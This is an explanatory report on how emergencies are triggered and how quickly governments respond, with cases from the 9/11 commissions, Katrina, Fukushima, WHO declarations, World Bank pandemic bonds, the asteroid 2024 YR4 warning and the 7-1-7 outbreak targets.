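Congress created the first of these bodies in October 1998 to assess how well federal, state and local services could respond to terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Its chairman was James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia. *Testimony of Governor James S. Gilmore, III* (Gilmore, 2003) explains that the statute required reports on 15 December in 1999, 2000 and 2001. By 11 September 2001 the panel had delivered two of the three, with more than 50 recommendations. In the 1999 report, it judged an attack with conventional weapons nearly inevitable. In the 2000 report, it found that the country had no national strategy against terrorism and called for a White House office to write one. The panel had also agreed on the conclusions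 of its third report at a meeting on 27 and 28 August, two weeks before the attacks.

The other body, the Hart-Rudman Commission, had already finished. Two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, co-chaired it, and it covered national security as a whole. *Testimony of Gary Hart* (Hart, 2001) quotes the commission's first report, of September 1999: "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers." The final report came out on 31 January 2001, 223 days before the attacks. It proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would take in the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

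Little had come of any of this by September. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Hart-Rudman report on 3 April (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001). In May, President George W. Bush asked FEMA to set up an Office of National Preparedness to coordinate federal programmes for dealing with the effects of weapons of mass destruction (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2001). This was a modest step towards what the commissions wanted, and it left in place a confused division of work among some 40 agencies. Under that division, the Federal Aviation Administration was in charge of a hijacking only once the aircraft's doors had closed.

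*Responding to Homeland Threats* (2002), from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, records a hearing held ten days after the attacks. Senator Fred Thompson said there that when such reports arrive, usually three or four senators turn up to a hearing, perhaps a newspaper runs something on page 16, and "nothing really happens". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* quotes Richard Cohen, a *Washington Post* columnist, who knew a member of one of the terrorism commissions and regretted never getting round to talking to him.

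Even if the government had acted on the Hart-Rudman plan in January 2001, its new agency would probably not have been ready before the September attacks. Bush announced a White House homeland security office on 20 September, nine days after the attacks, but Congress did not pass the law creating a full department until November 2002, and most of the agencies moved into it in March 2003. The process took 18 months even with strong public demand for action. If Bush had embraced the plan in February 2001, he would perhaps have had a draft bill by September.

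In 2001, unlike in 1914, no interim arrangement was in place. Congress had not given anyone temporary authority over the 40 agencies while it considered a permanent solution. Neither commission had proposed an easy first step for the months before its main recommendation could take effect, such as naming one official to direct the agencies in an attack. It is far from clear that such an official would have prevented the hijackings, but someone would at least have been in charge that morning.

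The Gilmore panel's own deadlines held. One of its members, Ray Downey, a deputy chief in the New York fire department, died at the World Trade Center. The panel met on 24 September, reviewed its August conclusions and left them unchanged. It published a summary on 31 October, 45 days before the report was due, according to the Gilmore Commission's *Advance Executive Summary* (2001). On 28 December Bush signed a law that gave the panel two more years and required two more reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2004) records a report every December from 1999 to 2003.

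The emergency also drew more attention to the panel's advice. In its last report, the Gilmore Commission counted 125 of its 144 recommendations as adopted and under way "in whole or part". That category is generous, and the panel was assessing itself. But the count fits the broader finding in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (Tama 2011) that commissions are most valuable during a crisis, when politicians are under pressure to change something and can't agree what. A commission that has already worked out its recommendations can offer them within weeks. The Gilmore panel could do so because its recommendations were two weeks old when the emergency came.

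### Hurricane Katrina and a plan in its first year

The new Department of Homeland Security issued its National Response Plan in December 2004. The plan set out how federal agencies should work together in any large disaster and replaced several older plans, including the Federal Response Plan, in use since 1992. The Gilmore Commission had advised in 2001 that the Federal Response Plan worked and did not need replacing.

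Agencies had 60 days to train people and fill the new posts, then another 60 to bring their own plans into line. After four months the new plan took full effect and the plans it replaced lapsed. The rest of the first year was for testing. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, eight months after the plan appeared. The official readiness date had already passed.

The White House's review of the response to Katrina, published in February 2006, found that key decision-makers at every level did not know the plans. The supplement for catastrophic disasters, which was the part needed for Katrina, was still a draft when the storm hit. The plan relied on a new kind of coordinator, the principal federal official, and the Department of Homeland Security had a list of people trained for the role. The day after the storm, the Secretary of Homeland Security gave the job to FEMA's director,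 Michael Brown. A House of Representatives committee pointed out that Brown had not completed the training. In July 2004, officials had spent several days on an exercise about a fictional hurricane hitting New Orleans, but they were still writing up the resulting plans when Katrina arrived.

Four months was enough time to distribute a document and declare it in force, but not for thousands of officials to learn new roles, and the timetable didn't require anyone to check whether they had. If the readiness date had depended on a successful exercise, it would have slipped, and the delay would have shown that officials weren't ready.

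The government had also given up its fallback. In 1913 Congress kept the old currency law in force alongside the new central bank, whereas in April 2005 the old response plan ended on the day the new one took full effect. The loss may have mattered less than this contrast suggests, because the new plan kept much of the old one's structure, and the federal response to Hurricane Andrew under the old plan in 1992 was notoriously slow. The Coast Guard, which served people best during Katrina, hardly needed a new plan. It rescued more than 33,000 people, using crews and helicopters that carried out rescues every week of the year.

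### The emergency centre near Fukushima

Japan had prepared much further in advance. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, it passed a law requiring an "off-site centre" near each nuclear power station. In an accident, officials from the national government, the prefecture, the towns and the power company would gather there to direct the response, including evacuations. The centre for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was in the town of Okuma, about five kilometres from the reactors. When the earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, it had been available for years and had hosted regular drills.

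The earthquake cut off the coordination centre's electricity, and its emergency generator failed too. Power came back in the early hours of 12 March, but most of the communication lines were still down, and the staff had little more than satellite phones. Many of the officials who were supposed to assemble there could not reach it or never set out. Before the power returned, the prefecture had ordered people within two kilometres of the plant to leave, and the government in Tokyo had extended the order to three kilometres. The officials meant to coordinate the evacuation had almost no part in either decision.

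The centre's planners had assumed that a nuclear accident would happen on an otherwise normal day, with working roads, telephones and mains power. The drills were based on the same assumption, so years of practice never exposed it. The formula at the start of this section would also have missed the problem, because the centre's set-up period was already over.

A fallback would have helped only if it did not depend on the same things as the original. New York had such a fallback in 1914, since the Clearing House could lend certificates to its members without help from the Treasury. Fukushima's designated backup was a government building in the coastal city of Minamisoma, where officials were already busy with the tsunami. The main centre in Okuma had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and as radiation rose, its staff had to abandon it on 15 March and move to the prefectural offices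 in Fukushima city, some 60 kilometres from the plant. Another ministry had recommended in February 2009 that the nuclear regulator address the lack of filters, but two years later the regulator had still not installed any.

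## Who decides that the emergency has begun

When the earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, it was obvious to most people there that an emergency had begun. The start of an epidemic or a bank run is usually harder to notice. Deadlines that run from a trigger can't start until someone or something determines when the trigger occurred.

Drafters can tie the start of an emergency to a measurement or leave the decision to named people. With a measurement, work starts when a figure such as a river level, a death count or a probability passes a threshold set in advance, so no official has to risk looking foolish by starting it. But drafters choose what to measure before they have seen the emergency, so a real disaster can fall outside their definition. California took that risk when it defined which AI incidents a developer must report. Named people cope better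 with surprises because they can consider any evidence they like, but they can also put the decision off, and worries about what the announcement will set off can sway them.

### The World Health Organization in January 2020

The International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement from 2005, rely mostly on judgement. A local authority that detects an urgent and unusual outbreak must tell its national government immediately, and the government has 48 hours to assess it. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. The government decides this using a checklist, which requires the outbreak to meet at least two of four conditions: a serious effect on health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

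WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which was the organisation's highest level of alert in 2020. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. An Emergency Committee of experts advises the Director-General, but its advice is not binding.

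The Committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened it the next day, after China announced new containment measures in Wuhan. By then China had confirmed 557 cases, including 17 deaths, and the virus was passing from person to person. According to the chair, Didier Houssin, half the members wanted a declaration (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020)). WHO (2020) recorded that several members thought it was too early for a declaration, given its "restrictive and binary nature". The Committee advised against declaring an emergency and offered to meet again in about ten days.

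The Committee met again on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) reports 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, and 83 cases in 18 other countries. The Committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared the emergency that day. Confirmed cases in China had grown nearly fourteenfold in a week, though wider testing probably accounts for part of the rise.

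The word "binary" suggests that some members were weighing the consequences of a declaration as well as the facts of the outbreak. The Committee had done this more openly in June 2019, when it declined for the third time to recommend declaring an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The disease had killed at least 1,346 people and had just crossed into Uganda. allAfrica reported that the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "nothing to gain" from a declaration and "potentially a lot to lose". A declaration would probably have prompted countries to restrict travel, which could have hurt the places that most needed help. That worry is sensible, but it is not part of the definition of an emergency. Devex reported that the declaration came in July, at the Committee's fourth meeting on the outbreak, after a pastor had carried the disease to the city of Goma.

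### The week before and the weeks after

In its May 2021 report, *COVID-19*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020, about eight days before WHO declared an emergency. The panel thought the International Health Regulations were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, partly because they require so much checking before anyone raises an alarm. It also thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

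The panel was harsher about what governments did next. Most took no forceful action after 30 January, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many waited until 11 March, 41 days after the formal alarm, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning under the Regulations. By then countries had reported 118,000 cases. The panel thought governments waited because they underestimated the threat, did not know how to respond, and saw fewer drawbacks in waiting than in acting when nobody was sure how bad the disease would be.

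Governments lost about five times as many days after the declaration as WHO had lost before it. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the panel accepted that an earlier declaration might have changed little because countries were so passive. Nobody can be sure of this, since a declaration on 22 January would have reached governments when there were far fewer cases to trace. But the declaration obliged governments to do very little, and issuing it sooner would not have changed that.

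### A new top level, and a quick decision in 2026

At both of its January 2020 meetings, the Committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, below a full emergency. The amendments that member states agreed in 2024 instead added a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". This may help prevent the confusion of February 2020, because a government waiting for the word "pandemic" would now be waiting for a legally defined term. It does little when experts are evenly split on whether an outbreak is serious enough to be an emergency, because the Director-General still has to decide yes or no.

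Health authorities declared an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May 2026. Tedros, the WHO Director-General, declared an international emergency early on 17 May but ruled out a pandemic emergency. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the Committee, according to WHO (2026). The Committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and WHO issued its formal recommendations three days later.

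Laboratories had confirmed ten cases, eight in Congo and two in Uganda, when Tedros decided that the emergency had begun. But eight of the first 13 samples from Congo had tested positive, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) treats both facts as signs that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count. A threshold of 50 confirmed cases would have been reached about three days later. Judgement was an advantage here, since few drafters would have thought to write a rule about unrelated patients in a neighbouring capital.

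The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By mid-November it had infected more than 11,300 people and killed 5,500, making the outbreak the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. The declaration for the outbreak that began in Congo in August 2018 took nearly a year, yet that outbreak ended with 3,481 infections. This comparison does not show that slow declarations work better, because other factors also affected the 2026 outbreak. The virus was a rare type with no approved vaccine, and armed groups were fighting in the area. The virus had also been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, a delay that a faster decision could not remove.

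### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank tried to take people out of the decision. Donors had been slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa in 2014, so in 2016 the Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to send money to the poorest countries early in an outbreak. Part of it worked as insurance. Investors bought bonds and collected interest, some of which donor governments paid. If an epidemic met conditions fixed in the contract, the investors lost some or all of their capital and the money went to the affected countries. Together with similar contracts called swaps, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover.

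A contract of this kind pushes its drafters towards numbers. Had the trigger been a WHO declaration, each decision by the Director-General could have moved millions of dollars from investors to poor countries, and both sides would have had reason to lobby. The Bank instead hired a company called AIR Worldwide to check whether an outbreak had met a list of measurements. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus:

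| What AIR Worldwide checked | Condition for a payout |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | 250 in countries belonging to the Bank's lending arms |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of all cases confirmed |
| Growth | Total cases rising exponentially |

The insurance paid out only if an outbreak met every condition. For Ebola, it would pay $45 million once 250 people had died, provided that at least 20 had died in a second country. The outbreak of 2018 to 2020 killed 2,299 people, more than nine times the main threshold, but nearly all of them died in Congo. Uganda recorded only a few deaths, so the insurance paid nothing.

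The bonds were designed for events that cross borders, as Michael Bennett, head of derivatives and structured finance at the Bank's capital markets division, told the Reuters journalist Strohecker, and the Bank had disclosed this condition. The condition makes more sense given that the West African outbreak, which inspired it, had spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Bank calculated that the Facility would have released about $100 million by July 2014 in that outbreak, according to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*. The next disaster was also a deadly Ebola epidemic, but it stayed mostly within one country. Some investors had asked whether bodies carried across a border would count, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

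The Facility did help Congo through a separate pot of donor cash, which a steering body could release within days by approving a request. In 2019 that pot paid $50 million towards the same outbreak for which the insurance paid nothing.

### When the insurance paid

Covid-19 took more than three months to meet all the conditions. Under the bonds' terms, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week wait lasted until 24 March. The growth test then needed two weeks of data. The pandemic first passed it for the period from 31 March to 13 April, and AIR Worldwide reported on 17 April that every condition had been met. On 27 April the Facility's steering body divided the maximum payout for a coronavirus, $195.84 million, among 64 countries. All the money had reached them by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

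WHO had declared its emergency on 30 January, which the independent panel judged to be about eight days late. The insurance trigger went off 78 days after the declaration. Some of the gap was built in, because the waiting period and the growth test ruled out a payout within about 14 weeks, even with perfect figures. *The devil's in the detail* (2025), an appraisal of several pandemic response financing schemes by Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, cites a calculation that the earliest possible date for Covid-19 was 9 April.

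An emergency response can become much more expensive in 14 weeks. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, WHO estimated that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month. The estimate rose to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The figures are rough, but they suggest that a payment that would have covered the whole response at the start might cover only a small part of it by the time it arrived.

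The Bank defended the design by saying that it had chosen the triggers with WHO, using historical data, and that the insurance was meant for the worst cases, with the cash pot for smaller ones. It also pointed out that the insurance had paid out $195.84 million, while donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. Although the pandemic was well advanced elsewhere, World Bank (2020) argued that the money came early for the countries it was meant for, since they had only 4,653 cases, 0.62 per cent of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions.

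That last argument is the most interesting, because a scheme for poor countries should arguably be timed by their outbreaks and not by Italy's. But the percentage implies a world total of about 750,000 cases, the figure at the end of March. The total was close to 3 million by the time the steering body allocated the money. Countries with few laboratories also report few cases, so the real number was probably much higher than 4,653. Some of the most useful spending, such as buying protective equipment and training staff, comes before a country's first patient, when the rules did not allow it to receive anything. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020.

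### An asteroid with a one per cent chance

A threshold has worked better for asteroid warnings. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and space institutions, issues a formal warning if an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The warning goes both to a group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect asteroids and to the United Nations, which passes it to governments.

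A telescope in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 rose as observations came in, and on 27 January 2025 it passed 1 per cent, the threshold for a warning. NASA's orbit centre, its European counterpart and a third group called NEODyS each calculated the probability separately. Once they agreed that it was above the threshold, IAWN prepared its first warning of this kind and sent it on 29 January. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the probability as 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's likely size as 40 to 90 metres, large enough for blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

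The probability of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell below 1 per cent on 21 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert on 24 February, when the probability was 0.004 per cent. The warning had come 33 days after the asteroid's discovery, but only two days after it crossed the threshold. The all-clear followed 26 days after the warning.

Astronomers expect the estimated probability of impact to climb for weeks and then collapse when an asteroid is heading for a near miss, though the pattern can look like an error. Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that every point on it is equally likely. If Earth is on the line, its width of about 12,700 kilometres covers about 1 per cent of it. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres, and Earth, still on it, now covers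 about 3 per cent. Further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes Earth, and the probability drops to almost nothing. IAWN had warned in its January notice that the probability might climb to tens of per cent but would more probably fall back.

Few emergencies are this easy to measure. The rule used a direct measure of the danger, whereas the World Bank had to infer the danger from deaths that officials might not record. An asteroid follows known laws of motion and doesn't change course in response to a warning, and no government has a reason to hide one. The possible impact was also almost eight years away, so astronomers could spend a month checking their figures at little risk. One gap in the rule is that it covers only Earth. A chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained until March 2026, when IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) announced that new observations had ruled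 it out.

The warning was also easy to issue because it didn't oblige anyone to launch anything. The mission planners met two days later and decided that it was too early to act. On 4 February the network's steering committee agreed to write again if the probability passed 10 per cent, the agreed level for planning on the ground, if it fell below 1 per cent, or if it was still above 1 per cent in April, when the asteroid would fade from view until 2028 (IAWN (2025)). This was the kind of graded alarm that the Emergency Committee had wanted in 2020. The measured probability determined when the network would send a notice, but people still had to decide how to respond.

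### Missed emergencies and false alarms

By normal standards, IAWN's rule triggers warnings very easily. If the calculations are sound, about 99 in 100 of the asteroids that reach a 1 per cent chance of impact will miss. The network accepts this because a false alarm leads to some letters and a few weeks of press interviews, and because it expects an object of this size to reach 1 per cent only about once in 50 years. Better telescopes will probably make such warnings more common, as Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* predicts, even though the danger will be the same.

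Lowering any threshold catches more real emergencies and raises more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a health agency examines 1,000 clusters of unexplained pneumonia over ten years. Ten will become major epidemics unless somebody acts, and the other 990 will die out by themselves. Two weeks after each cluster appears, the agency counts the cases and raises an alarm if the count has reached its threshold. An alarm at that point prevents the epidemic, and each missed epidemic costs $1 billion. The table adds the cost of the alarms to the cost of the missed epidemics. All the figures here and in the table are invented.

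| Threshold | Epidemics caught | Epidemics missed | False alarms | Total cost at $10 million an alarm | Total cost at $300 million an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 9 | 1 | 99 | $2.08 billion | $33.4 billion |
| 50 cases | 6 | 4 | 20 | $4.26 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 100 cases | 3 | 7 | 2 | $7.05 billion | $8.5 billion |

For the same disease, the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on the cost of the response. If an alarm means sending a team of investigators for $10 million, the agency should set the threshold at 20 cases and accept that 99 out of 108 alarms will be false. If it means closing a port and several schools for $300 million, the best of these thresholds is 100 cases, even though the agency then misses seven out of ten epidemics.

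The general rule is to lower the threshold as long as

*q* > *C* / *L*,

where *q* is the share of real emergencies among the extra alarms, *C* is the cost of an alarm and *L* is the loss that a timely alarm prevents. Moving from 50 cases to 20 adds 82 alarms, of which three are real, so *q* is 3.7 per cent. That is worth doing when *C* / *L* is 1 per cent, as it is for the investigators, but not when it is 30 per cent, as it is for the closures.

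Two of the example's simplifications matter. In a growing outbreak, many of the misses would be delays. If cases double every three days, a cluster grows from 20 cases to 100 in a week, so a high threshold is less harmful than it looks, provided that a week's delay doesn't matter much. The example also assumes that people respond to the ninetieth false alarm as they did to the first. If false alarms under the low threshold wearied people so much that each correct alarm prevented only half the damage, the low threshold's total cost with $10 million alarms would rise from $2.08 billion to $6.58 billion, and a threshold of 50 cases would be cheaper.

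The agency could also respond in two stages, sending investigators to every cluster that reaches 20 cases and ordering closures only where they find good reason. Suppose the investigators correctly pick out eight of the nine real epidemics and wrongly pick four of the 99 harmless clusters. The investigations cost $1.08 billion, the 12 closures cost $3.6 billion and the two missed epidemics cost $2 billion. The total is $6.68 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for the best single threshold for closures. The saving depends on the investigators being quick. If their work delayed the closures long enough for each of the eight epidemics to do another $230 million of damage, the single threshold would be cheaper.

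## Whether response targets of hours and days are realistic

The invented health agency saved money by investigating first only if its investigators were quick. Disease outbreaks are a good way to check how quick real investigators are, because several health ministries have timed themselves against the same target, called 7-1-7. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete a first set of response actions. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed it in 2021 with colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit.

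### What the target measures

If a disease is not normally present, the first seven days start when the earliest linked patient falls ill. If it is always around, they start when cases rise a set amount above the usual level. Detection is the day on which anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day on which a responsible health authority hears of it. The authority then has seven days for seven actions:

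1. send out investigators
2. analyse the outbreak and assess the risk
3. confirm the cause in a laboratory
4. begin treating patients properly and preventing infection in clinics
5. begin countermeasures in the community, such as vaccination
6. begin informing the public
7. set up a way of coordinating everyone

Most of these actions only have to begin within the week, so a country can meet the target long before it controls the outbreak.

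In 2022 Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease. Lamorde (2023) dates its emergence to 5 August and its detection to 17 September, more than six weeks later. Health workers notified the authorities the same day, and the early response was complete on 26 September. Uganda therefore met the one-day limit for notification, but missed the limit for detection by over a month and the limit for early response by two days.

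Nobody can deliberately meet the first limit, because nobody knows at the time that the seven days have started. Investigators work out the date afterwards. The other two limits start from a known event, as AI reporting periods do when a developer learns of an incident, so a legislature could make them duties of a named office. To speed up detection, the legislature can only fund things like clinics, laboratories and training, then check later whether they helped.

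### How often countries meet it

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, which covered 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Step | Limit | Events that met it | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 54% | 6 days | 0–157 days |
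| Notification | 1 day | 71% | Under a day | 0–24 days |
| Early response | 7 days | 49% | 8 days | 0–72 days |

Only 11 events, or 27 per cent, met all three limits. The median times were close to the limits, so a typical event met or missed them narrowly, but the slowest took months.

In 80 per cent of events, someone took the first response action within a day of notification, but the slowest of the seven actions delayed the full response, often because money, laboratory results or supplies were missing. Detection was delayed most by health workers who did not suspect the disease, and notification by people who noticed an event but did not tell the right authority.

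The type of disease also mattered a lot. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, such as Lassa fever, met the whole target. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease did, and the median response to those took 31 days. This is probably partly because Lassa fever frightens people more than measles does, though Bochner and colleagues point to the number of separate units that have to cooperate on vaccination.

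These results may slightly overstate how well governments performed. Governments chose which events to include and assessed their own performance. Where the date of a response action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which can make a response look faster than it was but not slower.

*Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* (Kakooza, Lamorde and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 42 events between October 2021 and December 2022. Uganda met the time limit for detection in 52 per cent of events, for notification in 74 per cent and for completing the early response in 45 per cent. It met all three limits in 24 per cent. Some of these events may also be in the earlier sample, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

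### The figures from 2026

The current evidence base is much larger. In August 2026, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* summarised five studies, published earlier that year, of 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. The Alliance is a network that helps countries use the target, and Resolve to Save Lives created and hosts it.

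Thailand supplied about 85 per cent of those outbreaks. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that two thirds of the Thai events involved a single patient, so many of them were outbreaks only in a loose sense. Half of the Thai events with complete dates met all three limits. So did 43 per cent of events in Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*), 48 per cent in Cambodia (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*) and four out of nine in South Sudan (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*). In Zambia, the share was 60 per cent for cholera but 33 per cent for mpox and unfamiliar hazards.

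Leaving out Zambia, 500 of the 1,028 events with complete dates, or 49 per cent, met the targets. The first study's 27 per cent is a poor comparison because most of the countries and kinds of event were different. Only 827 of Thailand's 1,435 events had every date, and only 58 of Cambodia's 134 had usable ones. If all the other events missed the targets, the shares would fall to 29 per cent in Thailand and 21 per cent in Cambodia. The true shares are probably between these figures and the shares for events with usable dates.

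The pass rate also depends heavily on how many days the target allows. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, assessed 83 African outbreaks from 2024 against a detection limit of less than three days, and 40 per cent of the outbreaks met it. Since the middle half of the detection times ran from one to seven days, roughly three quarters would have met a seven-day limit. They count an outbreak as detected when the first patient reaches a health facility, which is an easier standard to meet than recording the outbreak. Countries notified 73 per cent of the outbreaks within a day and began responding to 59 per cent within two days.

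Targets of a few hours are harder to judge. Thai law requires health workers to report 13 especially dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague, within three hours, and officials to investigate within 12. Watakulsin and colleagues measured in days, so their figures cannot show how often anyone meets those limits. In the wider group of dangerous and emerging diseases, health workers reported 189 of 211 events within a day, which is a good result. But a hospital that took 20 hours to report one of the 13 diseases would meet the one-day target in 7-1-7 and still miss the legal limit.

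### Meeting three limits at once

An event has to pass three tests to meet the whole target, so the combined share can be low even if each step goes fairly well. Suppose that success at one step told us nothing about success at the others. With the shares in Bochner and colleagues' study, the proportion of events passing all three would be

0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49 ≈ 0.19.

If meeting one limit had no bearing on meeting the others, about eight of the 41 events would have met all three. The actual number was 11, or 27 per cent. If every event that met the response limit had also met the other two, the share would have been 49 per cent, so the observed share is closer to what independence would produce.

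The gap between 19 and 27 per cent suggests that an event which goes well at one step tends to go well at the next. Part of this pattern comes from mixing easy and hard diseases. Repeating the multiplication within each of the six disease groups and adding up the results gives 8.8 expected successes instead of 7.6, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The remaining difference of two events could easily be luck in a sample this small.

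The later studies support that suspicion:

| Study | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three, if independent | All three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 54% | 71% | 49% | 19% | 27% |
| Kakooza and colleagues, Uganda | 52% | 74% | 45% | 17% | 24% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 72% | 98% | 59% | 42% | 43% |
| Mom and colleagues, Cambodia | 62% | 88% | 86% | 47% | 48% |
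| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 85% | 73% | 83% | 52% | 50% |
| Lako and colleagues, South Sudan | 50% | 91% | 56% | 25% | 44% |

In the three largest samples, the observed share is within two percentage points of the share expected from independence. South Sudan is the exception, but it had only nine complete records. (In Thailand and South Sudan, each column covers the events with dates for that step, so the samples differ slightly from column to column.)

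If the steps are close to independent, fixing one will not fix the others. Independence seems plausible, since a nurse may detect the event, a district officer may report it and a national laboratory may confirm it. It would also make a combined target harder to meet than each separate limit. A country that met each limit 80 per cent of the time would meet all three only 51 per cent of the time. To meet all three in 80 per cent of events, it would need about 93 per cent at each step.

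### A vaccine in 100 days

The 7-1-7 target ends with the first response measures and does not cover the development of new vaccines. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed a separate target of having a vaccine against a new threat ready within 100 days. In June of that year, the G7 governments took up this target as the 100 Days Mission and extended it to tests and treatments.

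The 100-day target is a little under a third of the time that Covid-19 vaccines took. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to complete a full-scale trial, 326 days later, on 2 December. The world had about 2.3 million confirmed cases on day 100 and more than 60 million on day 326. A faster vaccine would clearly have helped, but the target was chosen because it would be useful, and no one had shown that developers could meet it. Counting from WHO's declaration of an emergency on 30 January instead gives 307 days.

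The first steps in 2020 were very fast. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, day 65. But Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial, which began on 27 July, took 114 days to reach its final analysis on 18 November. The researchers had to wait until enough participants caught Covid-19 to compare the vaccinated group with the others. More money could not have made participants fall ill sooner, although a larger trial would have shortened the wait.

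Before an outbreak, developers can also design and test vaccines against related viruses, as they had done with earlier coronaviruses, and store doses of promising candidates. Researchers can write trial plans and train staff, and regulators can agree what evidence they will accept. But nobody can identify the new strain or show that a vaccine protects people from it until the outbreak begins. Rare side effects may appear only after very many people have had the vaccine. A 100-day timetable will usually require regulators to authorise limited use on less evidence than they had in December 2020.

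Uganda has twice tried to start a vaccine trial during an outbreak of Sudan virus, for which no licensed vaccine existed. In 2022 the first trial doses arrived on 8 December, 79 days after the government declared the outbreak. That was quick by past standards and well within 100 days, but the virus had stopped spreading and researchers had nobody at risk to vaccinate. The government declared another outbreak on 30 January 2025, and a trial began four days later. Doses were already in the country, and researchers had a protocol and trained teams from 2022.

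The four days measure how long it took to start testing a vaccine that already existed, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to invent one. The outbreak ended on 26 April after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few to show whether the vaccine worked. Still, preparation cut 75 days from the part of the process that people could control.

### An unrealistic target or a useful measure

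Countries miss the 7-1-7 target at least half the time, but the one-day limit for notification is more realistic than that suggests. Every study found that countries met it in more than 70 per cent of events. There is a stronger case for calling the detection limit unrealistic, because the most common obstacle that Watakulsin and colleagues recorded was patients waiting before they sought care, and ministries cannot order people to see a doctor sooner.

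The response limit is harder to classify, because many of the obstacles are mundane. In Liberia, money shortages and logistics problems made up about two thirds of the recorded obstacles to early response, and staff mentioned broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel. Officials in South Sudan sometimes waited two weeks for approval of outbreak funds. A team that has to wait that long will miss a seven-day limit, but a government can remove the delay by approving the money in advance. Nigeria set up a fund for early investigations, and Bochner and colleagues report that the median response time fell from six days to two.

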